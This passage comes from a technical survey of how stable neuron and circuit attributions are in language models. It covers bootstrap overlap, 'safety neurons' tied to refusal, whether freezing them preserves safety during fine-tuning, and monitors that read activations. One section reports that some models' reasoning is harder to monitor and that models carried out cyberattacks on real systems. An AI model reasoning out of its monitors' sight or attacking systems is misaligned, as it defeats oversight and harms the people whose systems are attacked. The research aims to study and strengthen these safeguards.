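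Each MLP block in Llama-3.2-3B contains 8,192 neurons, so two tasks could use different neurons in every block and still have the same circuit in an analysis of whole blocks. At the neuron level, circuits for different tasks barely overlap, except those for the easy and hard science questions, whose overlap is 0.35 to 0.56.

The names task is an exception to the pattern of specificity, because ablating its neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged. Li and Subramani studied the same task using SAE latents in Gemma 2 2B. Ablating the 256 latents that recurred across examples also left accuracy unchanged, but ablating the top latents for each individual example made the correct name far less likely. They conclude that the recurring latents represent the sentence template, while the latents that select the name vary from example to example. A circuit built from recurring units can therefore miss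 units that matter to the answer, and low reuse can reflect real differences in what the model computes as well as noise in the scores.

### Repeating one method on resampled data

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, traced how variation enters at each stage, from the effect of a connection on one input to the final circuit. They first measured exact effects in GPT-2 small by patching every connection separately for each input, both on the names task and on a task that requires predicting a year later than the one in the prompt.

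For a typical connection, the standard deviation across inputs was about half the mean effect. The measurements involve no approximation, so this variation comes from the model and the inputs. With EAP's gradient estimates, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

An average can be reliable despite such variation. If the standard deviation equals the mean, averaging over 100 independent inputs reduces the standard error to 10% of the mean. But the set of selected connections can still change when many have similar averages and the analyst keeps only those above a cutoff. Suppose a circuit has 20 connections and several others score just below the cutoff. If new data change the averages slightly and 5 others replace 5 of the 20, the Jaccard index between the old and new circuits is 15/25, or 0.60.

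To measure this effect, Méloux and colleagues used the bootstrap, drawing 100 new datasets from the original with replacement. Each new dataset repeated some examples and left out about 37% of the original ones. They reran the whole EAP-IG procedure on each dataset and compared every pair of resulting circuits. The models were GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version, and the tasks were the two above and subject-verb agreement.

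The Jaccard index between circuits averaged 0.561 across models and tasks when the data was resampled, 0.790 when entirely new datasets were generated for the same tasks, and 0.799 when the prompts were paraphrased. The paper interprets this as a sign that the general mechanism is more stable than the particular connections. But the higher figure for new datasets is surprising, because newly generated data should vary at least as much as resampled data. The circuits from new data also matched the full model much better. On the names task, circuits for Llama-3.2-1B disagreed with the full model's prediction on 66% of inputs after resampling but on only 15% with new datasets. The original and generated datasets may therefore differ in some other way, such as size or difficulty, and 0.561 may overstate how unstable the method is on well-chosen data.

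Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest that a circuit should have an average index of at least 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples to be called stable. Of the eight bootstrap results they tabulate, only the one for subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small reaches 0.8, with a score of 1.00. That score is less impressive because the circuit usually consists of a single connection.

### Changing the method on the same data

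Méloux and colleagues also kept the data fixed and varied the scoring formula, the way of averaging over examples, and the replacement activation. They compared each resulting circuit with the median circuit. The median circuit always came from a version of IG-inputs, except for the single-connection circuit, on which several formulas agreed. The table shows these results beside the bootstrap results for EAP-IG.

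| Model and task | EAP-IG with itself, resampled data | EAP with the median circuit | IG-activations with the median circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, names | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.04 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, names | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, verb agreement | 0.66 | 0.35 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, names | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.13 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, verb agreement | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
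| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, later year | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.10 |

In three of the six rows, switching from EAP-IG to EAP changed the circuit about as much as resampling the data did, or less. An overlap of 0.40 between the two methods is not good evidence that they disagree if one method's own circuits overlap by only 0.39 across resamples. IG-activations, by contrast, has an overlap with the median circuit that is below the bootstrap figure in every row, which fits the earlier finding that it measures something else.

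The two Jaccard indices of 0.04 reflect quite different kinds of overlap. In GPT-2 small, IG-activations selected 5 connections and the median circuit had 20, with only one in common. In Llama-3.2-1B, IG-activations selected 117 connections and the median circuit had 7, 5 of which were among the 117. The index is low in the second case mainly because one circuit is much larger than the other. Reporting the circuit sizes and the number of shared connections would make this difference clear.

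Chance alone doesn't explain either case. GPT-2 small has 32,491 possible connections, so a random set of 5 and a random set of 20 would share a connection only about 0.3% of the time.

Low overlap between circuits suggests that a model has several mechanisms for a task only if the circuits reproduce the model's behavior. On the names task, every Llama circuit in this comparison failed to do so, disagreeing with the full model on more than half of the inputs. But the GPT-2 circuits with 5 and 20 connections disagreed with the full model on only 10% and 11% of inputs. Either GPT-2 has more than one sufficient mechanism, or the test is too easy to tell the circuits apart.

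A wider experiment on the later-year task suggests that circuits can share a stable core even when their other connections vary. Méloux and colleagues varied several choices at once and obtained 330 circuits for GPT-2 small. Only 464 of the 32,491 connections appeared in any circuit. Of these, 94 appeared in at least 30% of the circuits and 7 in more than 80%. A claim about those 7 connections would be much safer than a claim about any one complete circuit.

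### Pooling scores over tokens

Li and Subramani pool each neuron's scores over tokens by adding them up. *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models* (Yamamoto, Kumon and colleagues, 2025) takes the maximum instead, because only a few tokens in a question may carry cultural content. An invented example with ten tokens shows how much this choice can matter. The norm in the last column is the square root of the sum of squared scores.

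| Neuron | Scores at the ten tokens | Mean | Maximum | Norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 once, −0.1 nine times | 0 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| B | 0.2 every time | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.63 |
| C | −0.9 once, 0 nine times | −0.09 | 0 | 0.9 |

The mean puts B first and misses A because many small contributions cancel A's one large one. The maximum puts A first. The norm ranks C above B, even though C works against the answer and removing it should make the answer more likely. An analyst looking for neurons whose removal harms performance therefore has a reason to prefer the maximum if the relevant information is concentrated in a few tokens.

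The maximum is biased upward on longer prompts, because more tokens give noise more chances to produce a high score. If a neuron's scores are independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, their maximum averages about 0.15 over ten tokens and 0.25 over a hundred. Yamamoto and colleagues subtract each neuron's score on a control prompt that contains the answer choices but not the question. This removes scores related to the answer format but may not remove all of the bias, because the control prompts are shorter.

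Their method scores each neuron by its activation times the gradient of the correct answer's probability. They count both MLP units and the individual query, key and value dimensions in attention layers as neurons. In Gemma 3 12B, they selected 8,087 neurons, less than 1% of the total. Masking these cut accuracy on BLEnD, a set of questions about everyday life in different cultures, from 64.2% to 37.9%. Masking random sets of the same size left accuracy at 63.6% on average. The selected neurons clearly matter for the task, but this comparison can't show that another way of pooling would have missed them.

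### Eight scores judged by what they find

In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) score neurons only at the final token, which avoids pooling over tokens. They keep the top five neurons in each layer of Llama 3.1 8B for each prompt, then use a clustering algorithm to find "communities", groups of neurons that they repeatedly select together.

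They compared eight scores by the share of prompts that the resulting communities explained. A community explains a prompt if removing it changes the prediction substantially, removing the MLP neurons in its layers also does so, and keeping only the community and a few "always on" neurons in those layers largely preserves the prediction. "Always on" neurons are those in their layer's top five on more than 20% of prompts.

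| Score | Prompts explained |
|---|---|
| Activation × gradient for the model's top prediction | 9.94% |
| Standardised activation × the same gradient | 9.04% |
| Activation × gradient for the actual next token | 8.88% |
| Activation × gradient for the margin between the top two predictions | 8.74% |
| Gradient alone | 6.31% |
| Activation × size of the neuron's output weights | 2.74% |
| Activation alone | 2.72% |
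| Standardised activation alone | 2.53% |
| Shuffled communities | 2.91% |

The scores without a gradient did no better than the shuffled baseline. That baseline is fairly demanding, because it uses neurons from successful communities and only mixes up which ones belong together. Changing the gradient's target made much less difference. But Shilov and colleagues didn't measure whether the four best scores found the same neurons, and two methods could each explain 9% of prompts with different communities.

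They compared their best score with a very different method. Feucht and colleagues had found 28 neurons in one layer that carry out addition, by learning which directions in the model's activations matter for arithmetic. The 40 neurons with the highest attribution scores on addition prompts included 17 of those 28, while 40 random neurons from the layer would include 0.08 of them on average. On questions about weekdays, the top 40 included 14 of the 15 neurons in the reference set. For a well-defined calculation in one layer, a gradient score that takes little compute can therefore agree quite well with a much more elaborate search.

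### Reading a low overlap

Low overlap can come from noise, near-ties at the cutoff, methods that measure different quantities, or redundancy in the model. These causes have different implications, and we can't tell them apart from the overlap figure alone.

Noise should shrink as the analyst adds examples. Units with almost equal scores may still change order, so overlap should be higher among the strongest units than around the cutoff. Two methods that measure different quantities will disagree even if each is perfectly stable. The analyst can check whether this explains a disagreement by giving both methods the same target, replacement activation and direction of patching, where their formulas allow it.

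Redundancy remains even with unlimited data and exact measurements. One community that Shilov and colleagues found consists of six neurons in six layers that make the model choose a word beginning with a vowel after "an". They removed the other MLP neurons in those layers, apart from four "always on" neurons, and then removed members of the community in every combination. They measured the change in the model's predictions by KL divergence, which is 0 if nothing changes. Removing all six gave 4.56, but removing any one gave at most 0.07, about the same as removing none. Several pairs of neurons could preserve most of the behaviour on their own, and some of these pairs have no neuron in common. Two studies could therefore find pairs with zero overlap and both be right that their pair was sufficient, but neither could claim to have found the only mechanism.

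Other communities depend heavily on individual neurons. In one that copies names from earlier in the prompt, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37, so a method that missed that neuron would have missed an essential component.

Ablating the shared and unshared parts of two lists separately can help distinguish these cases. Yamamoto and colleagues did this after selecting neurons in Gemma 3 12B twice, once with BLEnD and once with NormAd, a set of questions about etiquette. The two lists had 8,087 and 7,989 neurons and shared 1,347, a Jaccard index of only 0.09, but random selections with the same numbers of MLP and attention units would share about 70.

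| Neurons masked | Number | Accuracy on BLEnD | Accuracy on NormAd |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 64.2% | 55.4% |
| All those found with BLEnD | 8,087 | 37.9% | 50.7% |
| All those found with NormAd | 7,989 | 47.4% | 49.7% |
| Only those on both lists | 1,347 | 55.2% | 54.1% |
| Only those unique to BLEnD | 6,740 | 51.4% | 51.1% |
| Only those unique to NormAd | 6,642 | 62.2% | 50.5% |

The shared neurons have a disproportionately large effect on everyday knowledge. Masking them lowered accuracy on BLEnD by 9.0 points, while masking the 6,642 neurons unique to NormAd lowered it by only 2.0. The two lists therefore share neurons that are important for this knowledge, despite an index of 0.09.

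The pattern was different for etiquette. Masking the neurons unique to either list lowered accuracy on NormAd by 4 to 5 points, while masking the shared neurons lowered it by only 1.3. The two sets of unique neurons had nearly the same effect despite having no neurons in common, so neither list identifies all the neurons that support the model's answers about etiquette.

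## Safety neurons: how they are identified and whether the same ones recur

Safety neurons are neurons that a study identifies as supporting safe behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests. Several research groups claim that a small share of a model's neurons is responsible for most of this behaviour, and that developers can strengthen these neurons, protect them during later training, or monitor them for signs of a harmful answer. Each use starts from a list of neurons, so it matters how a study selects them and whether other data would have produced the same list.

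### What researchers claim

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, trained Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma models of about 7 billion parameters in two stages. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) taught the models to follow instructions, and direct preference optimisation (DPO) then taught them to prefer harmless answers. To see how many neurons account for the effect of the second stage, the researchers copied activations from the DPO model into the SFT model while it wrote an answer:

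1. They ran the DPO model on the text so far and saved the activations of the chosen neurons.
2. They ran the SFT model on the same text with those activations pasted in.
3. They added the token it predicted to the text and repeated the process.

About 20,000 neurons, 2.9% to 5.7% of each model's total, were enough to recover over 90% of the DPO model's safety performance. Random sets with the same number of neurons in each layer had no effect. The later version of the paper, *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment*, also reports the share of safety neurons as about 5%.

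The 90% appears to be a ratio of scores, which makes the effect look larger than it was. A separate model rated each answer, with lower scores meaning safer. On one set of prompts, Gemma scored −8.2 after SFT, −12.6 with the neurons patched and −13.6 after DPO. The patched score is 93% of the DPO score, but the unpatched score was already 60% of it. Patching closed 4.4 points of a 5.4-point gap, or 81%. The same calculation for all four sets of harmful prompts gives these shares of the gap:

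| Model | BeaverTails | RedTeam | HarmBench | JailBreakLLMs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 102% | 104% | 81% | 80% |
| Mistral | 97% | 87% | 82% | 74% |
| Gemma | 81% | 67% | 71% | 77% |

This is still a large effect for so few neurons, and patching them hardly changed how well the SFT models predicted ordinary text. But the training method made the effect easier to achieve because it only rescaled activations inside the MLP blocks, so patching every MLP neuron would have restored the behaviour completely. Developers usually train all of a model's weights, and Chen and colleagues say they don't know how this would affect their result.

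*Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports an even smaller share, less than 1% of all parameters. Removing these neurons made models much less safe, while removing random ones made little difference. It defines a neuron as a row or column of a weight matrix, and in Llama 2 7B Chat 77% of the safety neurons are in attention layers. Chen and colleagues scored only MLP neurons, so they could not have found most of these.

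To strengthen safety, Zhao and colleagues trained only the selected neurons, using 50 examples of refusals. For Llama 3 8B, the share of harmful requests that succeeded fell from 65.5% to 2.0%, averaged over direct requests and three kinds of adversarial prompt. Scores on three general tests rose slightly. However, their main comparison is with a different safety method. Applying the same training to random neurons would better test whether the selection mattered.

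Chu, Sun and Weng (2026), in *From Detection to Refusal*, strengthened three kinds of components without training by multiplying their output weights by a constant: safety neurons, attention heads that respond to harmful words, and heads that help to write refusals. Across six models, the average share of safe answers to adversarial prompts rose from 43.2% to 69.7%, while accuracy on ordinary tasks fell by 1.7%. Strengthening all three together worked better than strengthening any one alone, so the neurons account for only part of the gain.

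Evidence conflicts on whether protecting safety neurons preserves a model's safety during later training. Zhao and colleagues strengthened only the safety neurons that were not also important for ordinary tasks, hoping later training would disturb them less. After training on mathematics problems, Llama 2's harmful score was 26.0 instead of 41.0, and Mistral's was 41.0 instead of 79.0. In *SafeSeek*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) identified a circuit with 3.03% of a model's attention heads and 0.79% of its neurons. When they left this circuit out of training for helpfulness, the model kept 96.5% of its safety. But in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) note that Wei and colleagues found in 2024 that fine-tuning still undid safety when such regions were frozen. This may be partly because Wei and colleagues selected individual weights.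 Li and colleagues raise another possibility, that other neurons take over the frozen ones' function.

Chen and colleagues trained a simple classifier on safety-neuron activations at the last token of the prompt to predict, before the model began its answer, whether that answer would be harmful. Trained on one set of prompts, the classifier averaged 79.4% accuracy on four others. That figure needs to be compared with the accuracy of always guessing the more common outcome and the accuracy of a classifier trained on other neurons. A classifier can also use information in neurons that doesn't affect whether the model refuses.

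### How the scoring rules work

Chen and colleagues ran both models on the same answers and gave each MLP neuron a change score:

change score = √[ Σ (a_SFT − a_DPO)² / T ]

Here a_SFT and a_DPO are the neuron's activations in the two models, and the sum runs over all T answer tokens. A neuron that differs by 0.5 on every token scores 0.5, while one that differs by 2 on a tenth of the tokens scores 0.63 and ranks higher. The formula contains no gradient and doesn't measure the neuron's effect on the output. It also tends to give higher scores to neurons with large activations. Because the safety training multiplied each activation by a learned factor, raising an activation of 100 by 1% adds as much to the score as doubling an activation of 1.

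Zhao and colleagues measure how much a layer's output h changes when they set a neuron's parameters to zero:

importance of neuron N for query x = ‖h_without N(x) − h(x)‖

The double bars stand for the length of the vector. For an MLP neuron, the score is the size of its activation times the length of the vector it writes, so an activation of 2 and a vector of length 0.5 give a score of 1. For attention, a faster version approximates the effect using the change in the attention pattern. Neither calculation uses gradients.

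A neuron counts as a safety neuron only if its importance reaches a threshold for every harmful query in the dataset. A neuron with an independent 99% chance of passing on each query would pass on all 200 queries in a dataset only 13% of the time, so it could easily be identified with one dataset and missed with another. The basic rule also doesn't compare harmful queries with harmless ones, so a neuron that helps the model read any sentence can qualify.

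SNIP and Wanda are pruning methods that Wei and colleagues adapted to find individual weights important for safety:

SNIP score = |w × ∂L/∂w|

Wanda score = |w| × ‖x‖

Here w is the weight, L is the model's loss on a refusal, and x lists the values that the weight multiplies across the dataset. SNIP applies gradient × input to a weight to estimate how much the loss would change if the weight were set to zero. Wanda doesn't use a gradient. A weight of 0.2 with a loss gradient of −3 has a SNIP score of 0.6. If x has an L2 norm of 5, the same weight has a Wanda score of 1.

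Chu and colleagues start with pairs of prompts that differ by one word, which makes one of them harmful. They average the residual stream r over each answer and take the difference as a "refusal direction" d. They then measure how far each MLP neuron writes in that direction:

d = average over pairs of [r(answer to harmful prompt) − r(answer to harmless prompt)]

score = average over harmful prompts of (o · d)

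The vector o is the neuron's average contribution to the residual stream during the answer. This score uses no gradients either. The refusal direction comes from comparing harmful with harmless prompts, but the neuron's score uses only the harmful ones. Suppose one neuron contributes 5 along the refusal direction on every prompt, and another contributes 3 on harmful prompts and 0 on harmless ones. The first neuron ranks higher, although only the second responds differently to harmful and harmless prompts.

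Yu and colleagues criticise earlier rules as unreliable heuristics and use gradient descent to select components instead. They attach a switch to every component and adjust the switches to keep the model's predictions close to the original with as few components on as possible. Like Matryoshka attribution, this method evaluates components together rather than one at a time.

| Rule | Unit | Gradients | What it compares |
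|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | MLP neuron | no | the model before and after safety training |
| Zhao and colleagues | row or column of a weight matrix | no | a layer's output with and without the neuron |
| SNIP | single weight | yes | the loss with the weight and, as an estimate, without it |
| Wanda | single weight | no | a layer's output with and without the weight |
| Chu and colleagues | MLP neuron | no | answers to harmful and harmless prompts, for the direction only |
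| Yu and colleagues | attention heads and neurons | yes | the full model and a reduced one |

Most of these rules therefore avoid the choices of path and backward rule that affect IG and LRP, but they require others, such as which two models to compare or how many queries a neuron must pass.

*Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) requires a measured effect on refusal for each safety neuron, a higher standard than that of Chen and colleagues, who tested their neurons as a group. It studies vision-language models, which take images as well as text. A linear classifier first narrows the neurons down to about a thousand candidates. The researchers then replace each candidate's activation with its mean and measure how far the probability of refusing a harmful query falls. They do the same for 300 control neurons from outside the candidate pool, distributed across layers like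 the candidates. A candidate qualifies only if its effect stands out from the controls after a correction for the number of tests, the probability of refusal falls on average, and the direction of the effect matches the classifier's prediction. The researchers then repeat the procedure to look for backup neurons.

### The same method on ten datasets

Li and colleagues argue that a real "safety region" should satisfy three conditions. Changing it should change safety, other abilities should survive the change, and different sets of harmful prompts should lead to the same region. Earlier studies had mostly checked the first two conditions, so Li and colleagues tested the third on four published methods: SNIP and Wanda together, the rule by Zhao and colleagues, a method for whole layers, and one for LoRA weights. LoRA fine-tunes a model by training two small matrices and adding their product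 to the original weights, which are themselves left unchanged.

For each method, they used the dataset from the original study and nine new samples of the same size, each covering many kinds of harm. They identified a region from every dataset and calculated

ten-way IoU = number of units in all ten regions / number of units in at least one

They also applied each method to ordinary queries, removed the units it found from all ten regions, and calculated the index again.

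| Method | Ten-way IoU | After removing units also important for ordinary queries |
|---|---|---|
| SNIP (weights) | 0.28–0.46 | 0.15–0.26 |
| Wanda (weights) | 0.55–0.72 | 0.25–0.37 |
| Zhao and colleagues' rule (neurons) | 0.48–0.62 | 0.14–0.19 |
| LoRA weights | 0.01–0.45 | 0.001–0.09 |
| Layers | no region found | no region found |

The ranges cover three or four models per method and, for SNIP and Wanda, several cutoffs. Selecting more weights raised the overlap. On Llama 2 7B Chat, the index for SNIP rose from 0.29 for the top 1% of weights to 0.42 for the top 9%.

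Wanda's higher overlap doesn't show that it is better at finding safety weights. One of the two factors in its score is the size of the weight, which is the same for every dataset. A rule that used only this factor would select the same weights for every dataset and have an overlap index of 1, even though it used no information about safety.

The figure of 0.01 comes from the LoRA method on Mistral. The choice of harmful prompts is an unlikely explanation, because all ten datasets for that method came from the same collection. A more likely cause is that many different pairs of LoRA matrices have the same product, so two training runs could change the model in the same way but have the largest matrix entries in different places. Implementation invariance is meant to rule out this problem.

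Li and colleagues reproduced the first stage of the layer method, in which the model's representations of harmful and harmless prompts begin to separate in the middle layers. The pattern looked similar for all ten datasets. The second stage tries to find the exact boundaries of this region by strengthening or weakening a range of layers and counting how often the model refuses harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as "How to kill a Python process?" The published code did not include the program for counting refusals, so Li and colleagues used GPT-4, which agreed closely with human ratings, but they could not reproduce the original counts. The upper boundary also varied across three sets of questions. For Llama 3, refusals peaked at layer 13, 16 or 28, depending on the set. The evidence that safety depends on the middle layers is therefore stronger than the evidence that it depends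 on a particular range of them.

### What a ten-way index can show

Li and colleagues call an overlap of 0.28 to 0.72 "low to moderate" and conclude that current methods don't identify a stable region. But an overlap index over ten lists is much stricter than the usual index over two. Suppose there is a fixed pool of true safety neurons and each dataset independently identifies each neuron with a probability of 0.95. All ten lists would share 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60, of the pool, and practically every neuron would be on at least one list, so the ten-way index would be about 0.60. Any two of the lists would have an index of about 0.90.

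Quite different sets of lists can also have the same ten-way index. In the second and fourth rows below, every list contains the same core of neurons plus some that are on no other list.

| Invented case | Ten-way index | Index for two lists |
|---|---|---|
| Each neuron found with probability 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Shared core plus a few unrelated neurons | 0.60 | 0.88 |
| Each neuron found with probability 0.83 | 0.16 | 0.71 |
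| Shared core plus many unrelated neurons | 0.16 | 0.49 |

The pairwise values would show which case is closer to the truth, but Li and colleagues present them only as heat maps. By the index's definition, however, two lists always share at least as much as all ten do, so any two neuron lists for the same model must have an index of at least 0.48 to 0.62.

The paper doesn't give a chance level, but if each list were a random 9% of the weights, the ten-way index would be about 6 in 100 billion. All the methods therefore find weights that recur, although, as Wanda shows, these need not be related to safety.

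On Llama 3 8B, removing neurons that are important for ordinary queries lowers the index from 0.58 to 0.19. If 100 neurons appear on at least one list before the removal, 58 of them appear on all ten. To lower the index to 0.19, the removal must take out at least 48 of those 58, and more if it also takes out some of the other 42. At least 83% of the neurons that recur in every list are therefore also important for ordinary queries by the same rule, so most of them are not specific to safety. Across the four models, this minimum ranges from 82% to 88%.

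This fits the rule, which never compares harmful queries with harmless ones, but it seems to conflict with Zhao and colleagues' finding that models kept their general abilities without the selected neurons. A likely reason is that the rule measures how much a neuron changes its own layer's output, and later layers may make little use of that change. If so, neurons labeled "important for ordinary queries" may also matter less than the label suggests.

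Chen and colleagues found a similar mixture using a different rule. They trained one copy of a model for harmlessness and another for helpfulness, and the two copies shared about 15,000 of their highest-scoring neurons. If both lists had the usual 20,000 neurons, the overlap index is 0.60. The shared neurons' activations had to differ for the two goals. Replacing these activations in one copy with those from the other improved one quality at the expense of the other. Large activations may explain some of the overlap, because they raise the change score whatever the training goal. They can't explain all of it, because the rankings for reasoning and other skills were much less similar.

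### How much the choice of data matters

For the neuron method, nine of the ten datasets are samples from one collection, which limits their variety. Only the original study's dataset comes from elsewhere. On Llama 3 8B, Li and colleagues added the datasets one at a time and recalculated the index for neurons that were not important for ordinary queries. When the last dataset came from the same collection as the previous eight, the index fell by 3.3%. When they reversed the order and added the original dataset last, it fell by 23.7%.

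If every neuron were equally likely to be on each list, a final index of 0.19 would imply a fall of about 15% at the last step. The actual fall was only 3.3%, which suggests that some neurons recur dependably, at least within one collection of prompts. Adding a second source then removes a substantial share of these neurons. Two sources are too few to show how many would remain after a third or a fourth.

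Li and colleagues also built datasets that each covered a single kind of harm, such as drugs or cybercrime. With SNIP and Wanda, datasets with more similar meanings gave more similar regions, with correlations of 0.51 to 0.77. These correlations are based on only ten pairs of datasets, so some could be due to chance. The correlations for neurons were weaker, at 0.12 to 0.28, so similarity of meaning explains little about which neurons the rule selects.

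Chen and colleagues report much higher stability. They repeated the training five times, changing only the random seed, and the resulting lists of safety neurons overlapped by more than 95%. Because the data stayed the same, this doesn't contradict the ten-dataset result.

Changing the language probably changes which safety neurons are identified more than changing the dataset does. Zhao and colleagues identified safety neurons separately in English, Italian, Chinese, Thai and Vietnamese, and the overlap between two languages was typically less than 30%. For the same three models, the ten-way indices imply an overlap of at least about 73% between any two of Li and colleagues' mainly English datasets, assuming lists of equal size. However, the two studies may have used different cutoffs.

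Li and colleagues varied the data within each method but did not compare the methods with each other or test whether regions with low overlap have the same effect on safety. If the low overlap comes from redundancy in the model, its consequences depend on how the identified neurons are used. Freezing the neurons identified with one dataset leaves other neurons that matter for safety free to change. A monitor can work well with any neurons whose activations predict harmful answers, even if another dataset would have selected different ones.

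### How developers use internal evidence

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) describes how Anthropic's interpretability team shifted from trying to explain networks completely to work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that a model's written reasoning may become a less reliable guide to what it is doing. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic therefore wants monitors that inspect activations directly. It already runs some in production but does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

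Anthropic also uses internal evidence to investigate incidents, including cyberattacks by its models on real systems. These investigations often depend on knowing why a model acted as it did, which its output may not show.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) describes the team's move from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific safety problems and measuring progress by experiment. By that standard, a monitor needs to predict harmful behaviour on new data, but it doesn't need a complete or unique list of safety neurons. Blaming particular neurons for an incident is a stronger claim, and would require showing that the same neurons still matter when the prompts change.

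## Intervention tests of neurons linked to refusal

In a July 2026 audit, Eswar and colleagues compared seven ways of choosing neuron rows. They zeroed the chosen rows and measured what changed on a general test of language ability and a narrower test of refusal.

Three of the seven methods use attribution: LRP, IG with a zero baseline, and a consensus ranking that averages their ranks. The other four use the average size of a row's weights, Wanda scores summed over the row, the row's mean activation, and random numbers.

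### Zeroing the rows that should matter least

For the general test, Eswar and colleagues zeroed the 30% of rows that a method ranked lowest and measured the model's perplexity. They then restored the model and zeroed the 30% ranked highest. With a good ranking, perplexity should rise little in the first case and a lot in the second. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B, which has a perplexity of 10.6 before any rows are zeroed. Stability is the Spearman correlation between rankings from 8 and from 128 text samples.

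| Method | Stability | Perplexity without the lowest 30% | Perplexity without the highest 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanda | 0.9998 | 360,083 | 976,078 |
| Mean activation | 0.994 | 139,874 | 930,749 |
| IG | 0.965 | 97.8 | 1.40 million |
| Consensus of LRP and IG | 0.945 | 66.1 | 1.54 million |
| LRP | 0.913 | 830 | 8.32 million |
| Random | – | 762,286 | 645,432 |

Like mean activation's, Wanda's ranking is very stable, but zeroing the rows it ranks lowest does far more damage than zeroing the lowest rows in the three attribution rankings. Increasing the samples from 8 to 128 raised Wanda's perplexity from 197,000 to 360,000, while IG's fell from 123 to 98. Wanda's ranking is probably stable because weight sizes don't depend on the text, which also raised its overlap in the ten-dataset study. Its scores correlate at −0.58 with IG's, so it tends to discard the rows that IG would keep. LRP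 is less stable than IG and also less accurate on this test, so a less stable ranking isn't necessarily better.

The last column is less informative than it looks. A model that guessed uniformly among Llama 3's roughly 128,000 tokens would have a perplexity of about 128,000, so every method in the table, including random choice, had already destroyed the model. Eswar and colleagues subtract the third column from the fourth to get a "validity gap", which they expect to be near zero for a random ranking. On this model, the gap is −116,854 for the random ranking and +790,875 for mean activation. Mean activation's gap looks like a success, but the damage from the lowest-ranked rows is a better guide.

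Even with the best rankings, zeroing 30% of rows greatly reduced the model's accuracy. With IG, average accuracy on eight benchmarks fell from 0.671 to 0.383. When only 10% of rows were zeroed, accuracy was 0.584 with IG but 0.325 with LRP, only slightly above the 0.313 with random rows.

A ranking could also do well just because its top rows are in the right layers. To check this, Eswar and colleagues built layer-matched controls, which zero randomly chosen rows, with the same number in each layer as in the real selection.

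| Rows zeroed (30% of the model) | Perplexity, Llama 3.1 8B | Perplexity, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| IG's lowest-ranked rows | 97.8 | 229 |
| Random rows, layer-matched to IG | 1,301 | 3,239 |
| LRP's lowest-ranked rows | 830 | 724 |
| Random rows, layer-matched to LRP | 459 | 649 |

IG clearly selected better rows within each layer than chance did, but LRP did not. LRP's advantage over Wanda and mean activation in this test seems to come from how it distributed the zeroed rows across layers, because random rows with the same distribution did slightly less damage than the rows LRP selected. Eswar and colleagues correctly conclude from these controls that layer choice can't explain the success of the consensus ranking, but the controls also weaken the case for LRP.

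They also report that rows on which the two methods disagree carry a stronger causal signal than rows on which they agree. When they selected the rows that LRP ranked low and IG did not, perplexity was only 28, compared with 66 for the consensus ranking. But these sets may differ in size. The two methods' lists have a Jaccard index of about 0.5, so about a third of each list, or 10% of the model's rows, is missing from the other. If the edit zeroed only those rows, it should be compared with zeroing the lowest 10% of the consensus ranking, which gives a perplexity of 16.

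### Making a model refuse more

The refusal test asks whether zeroing selected rows makes a model refuse harmful requests that it previously answered. Eswar and colleagues edited three instruction-tuned Llama models and Qwen3-8B, with separate edits for five kinds of request: hate, crime, adult, medical and legal. They scored the rows using 64 pairs of similar harmful and harmless prompts, in five steps:

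1. They measured a refusal margin at the end of each prompt, which is the score of tokens that typically open a refusal minus the score of tokens that typically open a compliant answer.
2. They used LRP or IG to divide this margin among the rows. A negative score means that a row pushes the model towards complying.
3. They averaged each row's push towards compliance over the harmful prompts and over the harmless ones, and turned each average into a percentile rank within its layer.
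4. They subtracted the harmless rank from the harmful one, then subtracted a penalty for rows that matter for ordinary text.
5. They zeroed the highest-scoring rows.

The final score is

score = (rank on harmful − rank on harmless) − λ × rank on ordinary text

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. With ranks of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.4 and λ = 0.5, the score is 0.4.

These rows promote compliance with harmful requests, and removing them increases refusal, so they are not safety neurons in the usual sense. The test can show that a score finds rows that affect refusal, but it doesn't identify the rows that produce refusals in the unedited model.

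The paper's main text defines the margin using the highest logit in each set of tokens, but its algorithm uses the average. Suppose the refusal tokens have logits of 10, 1 and 1, and the compliance tokens all have 6. The margin is 4 with the highest logits and −2 with the averages, so the model leans towards refusing under the first definition but not under the second. The two definitions can also rank rows differently, because credit flows through only one token per set under the first and through all of them under the second. Anyone repeating the experiment would need to know which definition the code uses.

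Before editing, Llama 3.1 8B refused 48.8% of the hate requests but 2.4% of the legal ones. One reason may be that the legal and medical requests are milder. Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), from the same laboratory, describe the legal and medical content to refuse as unqualified advice.

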